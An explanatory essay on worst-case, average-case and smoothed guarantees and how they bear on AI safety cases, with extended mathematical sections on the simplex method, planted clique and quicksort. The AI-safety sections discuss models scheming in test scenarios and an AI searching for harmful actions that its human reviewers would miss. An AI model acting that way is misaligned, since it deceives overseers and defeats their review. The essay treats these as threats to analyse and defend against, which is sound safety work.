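# Worst-Case, Average-Case and Smoothed Guarantees in AI Safety Claims

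## Three kinds of guarantee and the question of who chooses the inputs

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a bound on how badly the system can behave over some range of inputs, such as the questions people type, the images a camera records or the web pages an agent opens. A guarantee may hold for every input in a stated set, on average for inputs of a stated kind, or for inputs that an adversary picks but cannot control exactly. Computer scientists developed these distinctions to compare algorithms, usually by their running time. AI safety is concerned with harm instead, and developers have begun to write formal arguments, known as safety cases, whose conclusions depend on which kind of guarantee they rely on.

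Take a system that accepts a million different inputs and fails on exactly one of them. If queries arrive independently and every input is equally likely, the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 queries is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-0.1}\approx 0.095,$$

or about 10%. A tester who ran 100,000 random queries before release would see a clean record nine times in ten. Someone who knows the failing input needs one query. Someone who knows only that it lies among 1,000 candidates needs about 500 on average, and someone who knows nothing but can work through the inputs without repeating any needs about 500,000. The system and its error rate are the same for all of these people.

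### The guarantees in symbols

$X$ is the set of inputs, and $\ell(x)$ is the loss when the system receives input $x$. In the example, the loss is 1 on the failing input and 0 on all others.

A worst-case guarantee bounds the supremum of the loss, which is in effect its largest value on $X$. An average-case or distributional guarantee bounds the expected loss, which is the mean loss with each input weighted by its probability under a distribution $D$. A smoothed guarantee bounds the highest expected loss an adversary can cause by choosing an input $x$ that random noise $z$ then shifts. There is also a high-probability or quantile version, which bounds the chance that the loss exceeds some level $b$. Engineers who run web services routinely use this version when they promise that 99% of requests will be answered within a set number of milliseconds.

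| Guarantee | Quantity it bounds | Value for the one-in-a-million system |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | $\sup_{x\in X}\ell(x)$ | 1 |
| Average-case | $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(x)]$ | 0.000001, if $D$ is uniform |
| Smoothed | $\sup_{x\in X}\mathbb{E}_{z}[\ell(x+z)]$ | 0.001, if the inputs lie in a ring and noise moves each choice to one of 1,000 nearby positions |
| High-probability | $\Pr_{x\sim D}[\ell(x)>b]$ | 0.000001, for any $b$ from 0 up to but not including 1 |

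An average cannot exceed a maximum, so a worst-case bound also holds on average for every distribution on $X$, and in the smoothed setting as long as the noise stays inside $X$. An average-case or smoothed bound does not imply the same bound in the worst case. *Containment Verification* (2026) similarly ranks AI safety methods by the adversarial scenarios each one covers. Empirical guarantees rank lowest because they cover only the finite list of inputs tested. Distributional guarantees come next, and universal guarantees rank highest.

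### What each guarantee leaves unproved

A worst-case proof holds on a set of inputs $X$ that someone has to choose. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a workshop supported by the US National Science Foundation, gives two typical examples. One is a proof that a neural network's output stays the same under small changes to its input, with "small" defined mathematically. The other is a set of input-output checks on ACAS Xu, a family of networks that steer unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Such proofs are hard to scale to large networks and need assumptions about the environment. Fog in front of a camera, for instance, need not be a small change in the mathematical sense. Participants also worried that designing against an exaggerated worst case could make a system so cautious that it became less safe.

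If $X$ is too large, the bound may be true but useless. Roughgarden (2018), in *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, illustrates this with a computer's cache, a small, fast memory that holds a limited number of pages of data. When a program requests a page that isn't in a full cache, the computer must fetch it and discard another. For every deterministic rule about which page to discard, there is some sequence of requests on which every request misses, so all such rules are equally bad in the worst case. Real programs tend to return to pages they used recently, so Albers and colleagues restricted $X$ to sequences with this pattern, for example those in which any $w$ consecutive requests involve at most about $\sqrt{w}$ different pages. On all such sequences, the standard rule, which discards the least recently used page, misses at most 1% of the time if the cache holds 10,000 pages. This is still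 a worst-case guarantee, but over a better-chosen set. Roughgarden calls allowing every possible sequence the "Murphy's Law" model of data and considers it paranoid outside cryptography.

Average-case proofs depend just as heavily on $D$, and another of Roughgarden's examples shows how small a change can break one. A coin toss decides whether each pair among $n$ people know each other. Someone then secretly picks $k$ of them and introduces them all to one another, and the task is to find this group. If $k$ is at least a constant times $\sqrt{n\log n}$, listing the $k$ people with the most acquaintances works with high probability. Everyone starts with about $n/2$ acquaintances, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n}/2$, and the introductions raise the members' totals above everyone else's. But if an adversary then deletes some acquaintances between members and outsiders, the members'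 totals fall back to about $n/2$ and the method fails, even though the group stays complete and, if anything, stands out more. Feige and Krauthgamer found a subtler algorithm that works despite this adversary, even for groups of order $\sqrt{n}$. Researchers call such mixtures of chance and limited tampering semi-random models.

An average also doesn't show how large rare losses are. The expected loss is one dollar per query both for a system that loses a dollar every time and for one that loses a million dollars once in a million queries. A high-probability bound limits how often bad outcomes occur, but not how bad they are. *Science of Safe AI* adds that probabilistic guarantees are hard to combine in practice when an AI component is part of a larger system of conventional software.

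A smoothed guarantee requires noise that the adversary cannot remove and bad inputs that are isolated. Suppose the million inputs contained a solid block of 1,000 failing ones. An adversary could aim at the middle of the block, the noise would shift the choice by up to 500 places either way, and the system would fail every time. With no noise, the guarantee is a worst-case one. As the noise increases, the adversary's choice matters less, until only the average case remains. Smoothed analysis became known for explaining why the simplex method, a standard optimization algorithm, is fast in practice. There, the noise can naturally be interpreted as measurement error in the data. Noise is harder to justify for text, because someone who types a prompt controls every character of it.

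### Inputs that depend on earlier outputs

When a system makes random choices, as a language model does when it samples its next word, it matters what the person or process choosing the inputs can observe. Inputs are oblivious if they are chosen without regard to the system's random choices or outputs, and adaptive if they may depend on its earlier outputs. If $r$ denotes the system's random choices, the worst expected loss on a single oblivious input is $\sup_x \mathbb{E}_r[\ell_r(x)]$. A selector who could read $r$ in advance would achieve an expected loss of $\mathbb{E}_r[\sup_x \ell_r(x)]$, which is never smaller and can be far larger. Adaptive selectors usually fall between the two, since they learn something about $r$ from the system's earlier outputs.

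Suppose the system in the example drew its one failing input at random when it started up. Any input chosen beforehand would fail with probability one in a million, so the system would have a strong guarantee against oblivious inputs. But if each answer also revealed whether the failing input had a higher or lower number than the one just tried, an adaptive user could halve the range with each query. That user would find the failure within 20 queries, because $2^{20}$ is just over a million.

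### Where a safety case relies on a guarantee

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and other safety-critical industries followed. A case has claims, the statements to be established; evidence, such as test results, proofs or field data; and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claims. Assessors also look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a step in an argument or a piece of evidence. The developer must answer each defeater or accept it as remaining risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists seven families of evidence, from experiments and formal methods to expert judgement.

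The choice of guarantee is part of the argument that links the evidence to the claim. A developer of the one-in-a-million system might offer a clean test record as evidence and claim that failures in use will be very rare. To get from one to the other, the developer has to assume that users' queries will resemble the test queries. If somebody then posts the failing input on a public forum, that assumption no longer holds, and the claim is false even though the test record is still accurate.

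The top claim in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an influential early framework for advanced AI, is that the probability of the system causing a catastrophe during a set deployment window is below a threshold, for example 0.1%. If every failure were a catastrophe, meeting that threshold over 100,000 independent queries would require an error rate below about one in a hundred million.

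The arguments supporting that claim use different guarantees. A control argument is that safeguards around the AI would stop it from doing great harm, on the assumption that some users and some models pursue the best strategy open to them. This is worst-case reasoning, but in practice it covers only the strategies that a red team (a group hired to attack the system) thinks of. A trustworthiness argument is that the AI will behave as intended because it did so across many evaluations. This guarantee is distributional at best, and Clymer and colleagues name two ways it can fail. One is distribution shift, as when users collectively put more effort into jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than the evaluators did. The other is what they call black swans, inputs too rare to appear in evaluation but common enough to appear in deployment.

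In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work in safety assurance, mainly criticize frontier AI safety cases for starting too late. Developers finish a model, test it, and argue that it is safe to release because they found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing it by firing birds into it is one step among many. The three also criticize a published AI safety case template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. This second fault matters more for the choice of guarantee, because the argument is where a developer would have to state how inputs arise in deployment.

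OpenAI and Apollo Research reported a training method that cut scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues use this as an example and read it as an implicit argument for risk reduction, which leaves a residual risk for the developer to accept or reduce further. But the figures are rates over test scenarios, so whether "under 1%" means a small risk depends on whether anything in deployment, including the model itself, steers towards the scenarios in which it still schemes.

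They propose managing risk over the system's whole life: identify hazards, reduce them, log what remains, and have a named owner accept it once it is "as low as reasonably practicable", the test that UK safety regulation uses. They concede that existential catastrophe fits awkwardly, since its severity looks infinite even when its probability is negligible. The UK test helps less here than they suggest, because the owner can't judge whether a further precaution is worth its cost without some idea of how likely the harm is. Any such estimate assumes something about how inputs are selected.

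Worst-case evidence does not seem to be the norm in research either, though the data are limited. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found worst-case or adversarial results in four. The sample had only one coder, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with such results is 17% to 69%.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

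In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) observed that AI safety researchers often assume things will go as badly as possible, for several different reasons that they tend to confuse. He admitted that he had confused these reasons himself until days before he wrote the post.

Shlegeris's most important distinction is between facing an optimizer and drawing from a space that is mostly bad. Suppose ten clever people check the actions proposed by an AI that wants to get something harmful past them. Of its million possible actions, 1,000 would do serious damage, and the reviewers learn to catch 900 of those. If the AI picked actions at random, the chance that a harmful one slipped through would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. But an AI that searches for an action the reviewers will miss still has 100 to choose from. Shlegeris argues that removing only some of the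 bad options achieves very little against such a system.

Training is different because stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, is not designed to find dangerous models. A dangerous model does no harm if training never reaches it, so the risk depends on how common such models are among those training can reach. If most of them are dangerous, training may well produce one. If half were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be about half.

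The right reply to a critic who finds a failure far-fetched depends on whether there is an optimizer. If there is, someone who predicts the failure can agree that the harmful action is very unusual and still expect it to happen. The critic then has to show that nothing selects for such actions, that they don't exist, or that they are too hard to find. Without an optimizer, the disagreement is about what the distribution looks like.

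*The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that capable AI systems are powerful optimizers that will seek out edge cases if their goals are misaligned. This would in effect make every deployment a worst case. The conclusion is plausible if a system is misaligned, can find the edge cases and is in a position to act on them. Capability alone does not establish all three conditions, so a safety case would have to argue each separately.

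Some processes don't fit neatly into either description. Commenters on Shlegeris's post noted that ordinary software users run into corner cases without any ill will, because they are optimizing for something and optima tend to lie at extremes. Another commenter described a selection process that ends only when it finds something bad. If developers keep training models, and each run has a tiny chance of producing one that can seize control, a run will eventually produce such a model with no adversary involved.

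Shlegeris's other reasons are more varied:

- Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions.
- A researcher may choose to work on bad scenarios because effort counts for more there. If the odds of success follow a logistic curve, extra progress has the greatest effect when the chance of disaster is 50%, roughly 25 times the effect it has at 1%. For someone who already puts that chance above 50%, the same reasoning favours scenarios that are better than expected.
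- Many unlikely failures can add up, a worry he calls "Murphyjitsu". A hundred independent failures with a 1% chance each would leave a 63% chance that at least one occurs.
- People generally underestimate how badly their plans will go.

Mary Phuong suggested a simpler division between reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to concentrate on the cases where they do. A safety case needs reasons to believe. The cryptographer's habit and the logistic curve are only reasons to put effort in a particular place, not evidence about what will happen in a deployment.

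Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher whose doctoral thesis dealt with worst-case assumptions, objected in the comments that most such assumptions make the problem impossible. He cited the no-free-lunch theorems, which show roughly that no learning method beats any other when every possible world counts equally. He allowed that one can treat a single aspect of the environment as adversarial, but said it must be chosen carefully from many. He expected assumptions based on experiment to generalize far, perhaps to human-level AI. He also thought the techniques then available could not make language models fully robust to adversaries.

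One reply was that this depends on the goal. No method can predict well in every possible world, but low regret is a sensible thing to ask for even in the worst one. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_t)-\min_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a),$$

where $a_t$ is the learner's choice in round $t$. Someone who guesses fair coin tosses will be wrong about half the time, but so will anyone who always calls heads, and the regret is close to zero. This rescues worst-case analysis from the charge of impossibility, at a price. If every fixed rule leads to disaster, a learner can have low regret and meet with disaster too. The commenter who made the point hoped that "not deliberately murder you" would prove a similarly sensible worst-case goal for a robot, and left open whether anyone could achieve it.

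### Four questions for each case

Between them, these arguments suggest what to ask about any system that comes with a guarantee.

*What selects the inputs?* It may be chance, the ordinary habits of users, a training procedure, an attacker or the AI system itself.

Selectors differ in what they know about the system. A selector may have fixed its inputs in advance, seen earlier outputs, or obtained the system's code and random choices. In the examples above, knowing more reduced the search from hundreds of thousands of queries to 20, or to one.

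How far the error rate can rise depends on how precisely the selector can choose inputs. If it can make any event at most a thousand times more likely, an error rate of one in a million can rise to at most one in a thousand. This limit doesn't apply if the selector can choose an exact input.

Whether an average-case guarantee is enough depends on how much one failure costs. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a single failure in 100,000 queries. If that failure would cost $10, it adds about $1 to the expected cost, and an average-case guarantee is enough. If it would cost $10 billion, it adds about $1 billion. Some safety arguments therefore cover only low-stakes settings, in which a few decisions cannot do much harm before the developer retrains the system.

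## The simplex method: slow on constructed inputs, fast in practice

Linear programming maximizes a weighted sum of variables subject to a list of linear inequalities. For example, a workshop might want the most profit from tables and chairs, given limited wood and hours. Each inequality rules out everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the permitted plans form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, and the best value always occurs at some corner.

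The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves from corner to corner of the polytope. Each move, called a pivot step, follows an edge along which the sum increases. When there are several such edges, a pivot rule determines which one to follow. The method stops at a corner with no better neighbour. Because the polytope has no dents, no other corner is better, so the answer is always right. The only possible loss is time, which researchers count in pivot steps.

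*Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) cites decades of experience showing that, in practice, the number of pivot steps grows roughly in proportion to the dimensions of the program. Roughgarden says the method routinely solves programs with millions of variables. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed programs on which it takes exponentially many steps.

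### Eight corners in seven steps

Kitahara and Mizuno (2011), in *Klee-Minty's LP and Upper Bounds for Dantzig's Simplex Method*, give a simplified version of the construction. With three variables, none of which may be negative, it is

$$\max\; x_1+x_2+x_3\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1\le 1,\quad 2x_1+x_2\le 3,\quad 2x_1+2x_2+x_3\le 7.$$

The polytope is a distorted cube with eight corners. Dantzig's pivot rule selects whichever change raises the sum fastest per unit, and in this version ties go to the lowest-numbered variable. At the origin all three variables raise the sum equally fast, so the rule selects $x_1$, which can rise to 1. Next $x_2$ rises to 1, where it meets the second limit. The third step lowers $x_1$ back to 0, which lets $x_2$ rise from 1 to 3 under the second limit, for a net gain of 1 in the sum. The table below shows the whole walk, with a 1 in the last column for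 each upper limit that the corner touches.

| Step | Corner $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ | Sum | Limits touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 000 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 110 |
| 3 | (0, 3, 0) | 3 | 010 |
| 4 | (0, 3, 1) | 4 | 011 |
| 5 | (1, 1, 3) | 5 | 111 |
| 6 | (1, 0, 5) | 6 | 101 |
| 7 | (0, 0, 7) | 7 | 001 |

For the first three steps $x_3$ stays at 0 and the walk is the one for the two-variable program. Then $x_3$ rises until it meets the third limit. From there on $x_3=7-2(x_1+x_2)$, so the sum equals $7-(x_1+x_2)$, and the way to increase it is to undo everything the first three steps achieved. Each extra variable therefore doubles the walk and adds one step. If $L_d$ is the number of steps with $d$ variables, then $L_d=2L_{d-1}+1$ and $L_1=1$, which gives

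$$L_d=2^d-1.$$

With 50 variables, that is about $10^{15}$ steps, which would take about 36 years at a million steps a second. A rule that raised $x_3$ first would have reached the best corner in one step.

Dantzig's rule takes the long path even when there are no ties to break, as in Klee and Minty's own scaling, where the variables have unequal weights. *U-Examples* (2026) reports that the rule took exactly $2^n-1$ pivots for $n$ variables in direct computations up to $n=12$. Researchers have since found similar constructions for almost every deterministic pivot rule. The best known randomized rules still need up to $2^{O(\sqrt{d\log(1+n/d)})}$ expected steps for $d$ variables and $n$ inequalities.

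No pivot rule can remove the difficulty altogether. In November 2026 OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as Kalai reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). The conjecture was that any two corners of a polytope are connected by a path whose number of edges is at most polynomial in $n$ and $d$. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Warren Hirsch first asked whether $n-d$ edges are always enough, Francisco Santos found a polytope in 2010 that needs about 5% more, and the question became whether any polynomial is enough. The simplex method moves along edges, so it cannot take fewer steps than the shortest path has edges. Every pivot rule therefore takes more than polynomially many steps on some programs, at least from an unlucky starting corner.

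Worst-case analysis underestimates the simplex method's speed in practice and is also a poor guide to choosing an algorithm. It favors the ellipsoid method of 1979, which solves every linear program in polynomial time but is far slower than the simplex method in practice. Interior-point methods, introduced in 1984, run in polynomial time and are competitive with the simplex method in practice. In the same week as the Hirsch result, OpenAI also produced a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends on $n$ and $d$ but not on how many digits the data have. None of these results explains why the simplex method is fast.

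One possible repair is to restrict the set of inputs, as Albers and colleagues did for caches. Kitahara and Mizuno bound the number of steps Dantzig's rule takes by a ratio multiplied by factors that grow much more slowly. The ratio is the largest positive value that any variable, or any unused part of a limit, takes at a corner, divided by the smallest such value. It is 7 in the example above and $2^d-1$ in the general version of that example, which is exactly the number of steps. A program with a small ratio has a useful worst-case guarantee, but computing the ratio is NP-hard, so a user may not be able to tell whether the guarantee applies.

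### Random programs are not typical programs

In the late 1970s and 1980s, several mathematicians studied the average case instead. Karl Heinz Borgwardt drew the inequalities independently from a distribution with no preferred direction and proved that one version of the simplex method takes a polynomial number of steps on average. For Gaussian data, the expected path has on the order of $d^{3/2}\sqrt{\log n}$ corners. Mordecai Haimovich and Ilan Adler fixed the boundaries and chose which side of each to allow by coin toss. They found that the expected path length is linear, which matches practice well.

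The proofs are correct, but the inputs they assume don't resemble real business problems. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* that in most real programs fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients are nonzero, because a constraint on one warehouse doesn't involve the other thousand, whereas in a Gaussian program every coefficient is nonzero. Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, quote the mathematician Alan Edelman's warning against linking a random matrix with the intuitive idea of a typical one.

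They also point out that better statistics on the same distribution would not help. All the programs close to one particular airline's schedule together make up an exponentially small fraction of the probability in Borgwardt's model, so the method could be slow on every one of them without affecting the average much.

### Noise on top of an adversary's choice

Spielman and Teng's answer, which they first announced in 2001, was to let an adversary choose the program and then blur it. In the form that Bach and Huiberts use, the adversary picks an $n\times d$ matrix $\bar A$ of coefficients, a vector $\bar b$ of limits and an objective $c$. Each row of the combined matrix $(\bar A,\bar b)$ must have Euclidean length at most 1. Nature then adds an independent Gaussian number, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, to every entry of $\bar A$ and $\bar b$. The simplex method has to solve

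$$\max\; c^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad(\bar A+\hat A)x\le\bar b+\hat b,$$

where $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ are the noise. The smoothed complexity is the largest expected number of pivot steps that the adversary can force:

$$\max_{\bar A,\bar b,c}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat A,\hat b}\big[\text{steps}(\bar A+\hat A,\;\bar b+\hat b,\;c)\big].$$

Without the bound on row length, the adversary could multiply every number by a billion and make the noise negligible. At large $\sigma$ the model becomes Borgwardt's. Once $\sigma$ exceeds $1/\sqrt d$, a row contains more noise than structure, so the interesting results are for smaller $\sigma$.

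The proofs all concern the shadow vertex rule. It starts from an objective that the first corner already maximizes, gradually shifts the weight to the real objective, and moves whenever a different corner becomes best. The path follows the outline of the shadow that the polytope casts on a certain plane, so it can't have more corners than the shadow. In the worst case, this bound is exponential in $d$. *Large Shadows from Sparse Inequalities* (Gärtner, Helbling and colleagues, 2013) shows that the Klee–Minty cube has a shadow with all $2^d$ corners on its outline, even though no inequality involves more than two variables. With Gaussian noise on every coefficient, however, the expected number of corners in the shadow is polynomial in $n$, $d$ and $1/\sigma$.

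Amit Deshpande, Roman Vershynin, Daniel Dadush and others then improved the original bound. *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method* (Huiberts, Lee and Zhang, 2025, first released in 2023) lowered the exponent of $1/\sigma$ to 3/2. Bach and Huiberts lowered it to 1/2 by choosing the starting objective at random, so the adversary cannot align the polytope with the plane of the shadow. The table gives the leading term of each bound on the shadow.

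| Result | Leading term | Growth when $\sigma$ shrinks 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng, 2001 | $\sigma^{-6}d^3n$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Deshpande and Spielman, 2005 | $\sigma^{-2}d\,n^2\log n$ | 10,000 |
| Vershynin, 2009 | $\sigma^{-4}d^3$ | $10^{8}$ |
| Dadush and Huiberts, 2018 | $\sigma^{-2}d^2\sqrt{\log n}$ | 10,000 |
| Huiberts, Lee and Zhang, 2023 | $\sigma^{-3/2}d^{13/4}\log^{7/4}n$ | 1,000 |
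| Bach and Huiberts, 2025 | $\sigma^{-1/2}d^{11/4}\log^{7/4}n$ | 10 |

The exponent of $\sigma$ measures how fragile the bad programs are. If the bound barely grows as the noise shrinks, even a tiny disturbance breaks the adversary's construction. Bach and Huiberts also prove that the exponent can't go below 1/2. For programs with about $(4/\sigma)^d$ inequalities, every simplex method, whatever its pivot rule, needs at least on the order of $\sigma^{-1/2}d^{1/2}\ln(4/\sigma)^{-1/4}$ steps with high probability. This is because so many inequalities can enclose a nearly round body with tiny faces, and any walk from one side to the other has to cross many of them.

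A polynomial bound can still be enormous. Spielman and Teng's bound for the complete method, including the search for a first corner, is about $\sigma^{-30}d^{55}n^{86}$ steps. With 100 variables, 200 inequalities and $\sigma=0.01$, that is about $10^{368}$ steps, although the polytope has at most about $10^{59}$ corners. For the same values, the leading term of the 2025 bound is about 60 million, if the unstated constant is 1. Judging from experience, the method would take a few hundred steps on a problem of this size.

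### What the noise is supposed to be

Eleon Bach and Sophie Huiberts proved the strongest smoothed bound and are also among the model's strongest critics. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, written with Alexander Black and Sean Kafer, they argue that the theorems are sound but that nobody has established what $\sigma$ stands for. They identify three interpretations in the literature and object to each.

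On one reading, the noise only shows that slow programs are isolated, so that a user would need bad luck to hit one. But Gaussian noise turns every zero coefficient into something else, and real programs are mostly zeros. So are the known slow ones. A theorem about programs with no zeros leaves it open whether a sparse slow program has fast sparse neighbours. Spielman and Teng saw this weakness and suggested noise that leaves zeros alone. Bach and colleagues reply with the Klee–Minty cube in another form, where the task is to maximize $x_d$ subject to

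$$0\le x_1\le 1,\qquad \varepsilon x_{j-1}\le x_j\le 1-\varepsilon x_{j-1}\quad (j=2,\dots,d).$$

Each variable has a lower and an upper bound that depend on the previous variable. When $x_j$ is at its lower bound, raising $x_{j-1}$ raises it. When $x_j$ is at its upper bound, it can rise only if $x_{j-1}$ falls. The same reversal doubled the length of the walk above. Under Bland's rule, which always takes the lowest-numbered improving move, the simplex method visits all $2^d$ corners in the order shown in the table.

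The reversal needs only a positive $\varepsilon$ and a floor that stays below the ceiling. The copies of $\varepsilon$ need not be equal. If they all start at 1/4 and noise moves every nonzero number in the program by up to 0.05, the copies end up between 0.2 and 0.3. Every floor still slopes up, every ceiling still slopes down, and the two never meet, so Bland's rule still takes $2^d-1$ steps. The full Gaussian model avoids this slowdown only because it also adds noise to the zeros, which real data errors would not do.

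The noise might instead represent rounding inside the computer. If so, less precise data should make solvers faster, since the bounds improve as $\sigma$ grows. But solver manuals and support staff recommend using integers where possible and double precision otherwise, because rounded coefficients tend to slow the software down.

Spielman and Teng offered the most natural interpretation of the random noise, which is that it represents measurement error. The problem is the assumption that the noise in each coefficient is independent. One constraint in PILOT4, a standard test program, requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.387405, with coefficients such as 8.598819 and 717.562256. If each of these irregular coefficients changes independently and at random by as little as 0.1%, the previously optimal solution falls short, on average, by more than the entire amount required. Bach and colleagues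 infer that the coefficients are accurate and related to one another in ways that independent noise destroys.

That inference is open to question. Lecture slides from Stanford on the same constraint treat the coefficients as estimates that may well be off by 0.1%, and show that the worst combination of such errors would produce a shortfall of 450%. On that view, the noise is real and the supposedly optimal plan was never reliable. Deciding which view is right would require knowing where the modellers got figures such as 8.598819, which can't be determined from the numbers in the file alone.

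### Assumptions taken from observation

Bach and colleagues propose by-the-book analysis. The analyst first studies how good software implements an algorithm and what its inputs look like, then turns those observations into assumptions, and only then proves a bound. This order matters because an analyst who starts with the proof tends to choose whatever parameter makes the proof work and look afterwards for a reason to think it is small.

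They read the source code of two open-source simplex solvers, Glop and HiGHS, and the manuals of two commercial ones, Gurobi and MOSEK, and interviewed developers. They found that solvers accept answers that violate a constraint by up to a small tolerance, typically $10^{-6}$. Users are told to choose units that keep the numbers in a moderate range. Many solvers also add random noise of about the size of the tolerance to the limits or the objective to keep the method from stalling.

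Their model has the same features. The constraint matrix stays exactly as the user wrote it, zeros included, and the algorithm itself adds random noise to the limits and picks a random starting objective. If both tolerances equal $\tau$, the expected number of pivot steps is at most

$$O\!\left(d^{1.5}\ln n\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{\tau}\,\ln\!\frac{d\,\kappa N\ln n}{\tau^2}}\right).$$

$M$ is the mean width of the polytope, which is the gap between two parallel planes that just enclose it, averaged over random directions. $\kappa$ describes how much the equations can magnify errors, $N$ reflects the size of the objective, and both appear only inside a logarithm. The bound holds for any program whose author doesn't know the random numbers in advance. It covers even the Klee–Minty cube, whose $\varepsilon$ form fits inside a unit cube and so has a small mean width.

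This explanation is better grounded than the one from smoothed analysis, but it is still incomplete. With values the paper considers plausible ($M=1{,}000$, $\tau=10^{-6}$, $N=10^9$), the bound for the main phase of a program with 100 variables and 200 inequalities is about 500 billion steps. Making the tolerance 100 times smaller should multiply the bound by about ten, but nobody has reported an effect of that size. The shadow vertex rule is also rarely used in practice. Most solvers use a rule called steepest edge, which theorists don't yet know how to analyse.

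The assumption about width has mixed support. Bach and colleagues measured width on two public collections of test programs. In the newer one, MIPLIB 2017, most widths were below that of a unit cube with the same number of variables. In the older one, NETLIB, 18 of the 58 programs they could measure had widths above 10,000. They suspect that poorly chosen units explain the large widths but haven't checked. They also admit that they switched from diameter to mean width halfway through the proof because mean width gave a stronger bound and was easier to measure, which is a mild breach of their own method.

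### Naming the source of the noise

The people who write linear programs for airlines and refineries are not trying to slow the solver down. The exponential bound applied to their programs, but pivot counts going back to the 1950s showed that almost none of them came close to it. A company that ran Bland's rule on programs submitted by strangers could not rely on its excellent record with past customers, because anyone could send it a Klee–Minty cube with 50 variables.

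A developer who bases a safety claim on noise should therefore say what physically produces it. In by-the-book analysis, the source is a random number generator in the solver, which adds noise of a known size after the input arrives and whose output anyone can inspect. Saying only that real data are noisy is much weaker. Suppose a developer argues that an attacker can't place a harmful image precisely enough to fool a camera-based system, because the sensor adds noise to every pixel. The developer would need to measure that noise, check whether errors in neighbouring pixels are correlated, and rule out an attacker who bypasses the sensor by feeding image files directly to the system. The developer must also account for whatever the noise leaves unchanged, since leaving the zeros unchanged was enough to keep the Klee–Minty cube hard for the simplex method. If there is no such source of noise,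 the developer can add noise on purpose, as randomized smoothing does for image classifiers, or argue for some other limit on the adversary, such as a cap on how far it can raise the probability of any event.

### An adversary who only helps

Smoothed analysis is a semi-random model in which an adversary chooses the input and random noise then perturbs it. In the hidden-group problem described earlier, which computer scientists call planted clique, the input is generated at random first and the adversary then changes it. This reversed order is useful for a different purpose, testing whether an algorithm relies on accidental features of the distribution its designer assumed.

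Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian suggested restricting the adversary to changes that make the right answer more obvious. Researchers call this a monotone adversary. In planted clique, it may delete acquaintances between group members and outsiders, or among outsiders, but it may not remove any within the group or add new ones.

In a random network of 10,000 people with a hidden group of 1,000, an outsider knows about 5,000 people, give or take 50, and a member knows about 5,500, so picking the 1,000 people with the most acquaintances finds the group. Suppose the adversary then deletes each member's ties to 1,000 outsiders, spreading the deletions evenly over the outsiders. Members now have about 4,500 acquaintances and outsiders about 4,890, so the method returns 1,000 outsiders. It had been detecting popularity, which went with membership only because of how the random model worked.

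Feige and Krauthgamer's algorithm still works against the adversary because it solves an optimization problem whose best solution, with high probability, is the group itself. Deleting other acquaintances can make rival solutions worse but doesn't change the group's score, so the group remains the best solution. An earlier method by Noga Alon and colleagues finds groups just as small in the purely random model but has no comparable guarantee against the adversary, a difference that a benchmark drawn from the random model could not reveal.

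The same test works on systems that no theorem covers. Someone evaluating a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons could make the requests it already catches blunter by cutting the polite opening or irrelevant background. A filter that responds to the request itself should still catch all of them. If it misses some, it was relying on the text that was cut, and its score on the original test set is weak evidence of how well it catches requests in a different form.

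## Sorting and hashing: how ordinary inputs become the worst ones

Some algorithms have worst cases that turn up every day, unlike the Klee–Minty cube, which almost never appears in a real business problem. Quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list, is one such algorithm. It takes one item as the pivot, compares every other item with it, moves the smaller ones to the left and the larger ones to the right, and then sorts each side the same way. The simplest version always uses the first item as the pivot.

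If the list is already in order, the first item is the smallest. Comparing it with the other $n-1$ items leaves nothing on the left and $n-1$ items on the right, still in order. The next pivot takes $n-2$ comparisons, and so on, for a total of

$$(n-1)+(n-2)+\dots+1=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

For a million items, that is about 500 billion comparisons.

A list in random order is much easier. Quicksort compares the items that belong in places $i$ and $j$ of the final order, with $i<j$, only if one of them becomes a pivot before any item that belongs between them. All $j-i+1$ items in that range are equally likely to become a pivot first, so the chance of a comparison is $2/(j-i+1)$. Summing over all pairs gives an expected total of $2(n+1)H_n-4n$ comparisons, where $H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$. For a million items, that is about 25 million.

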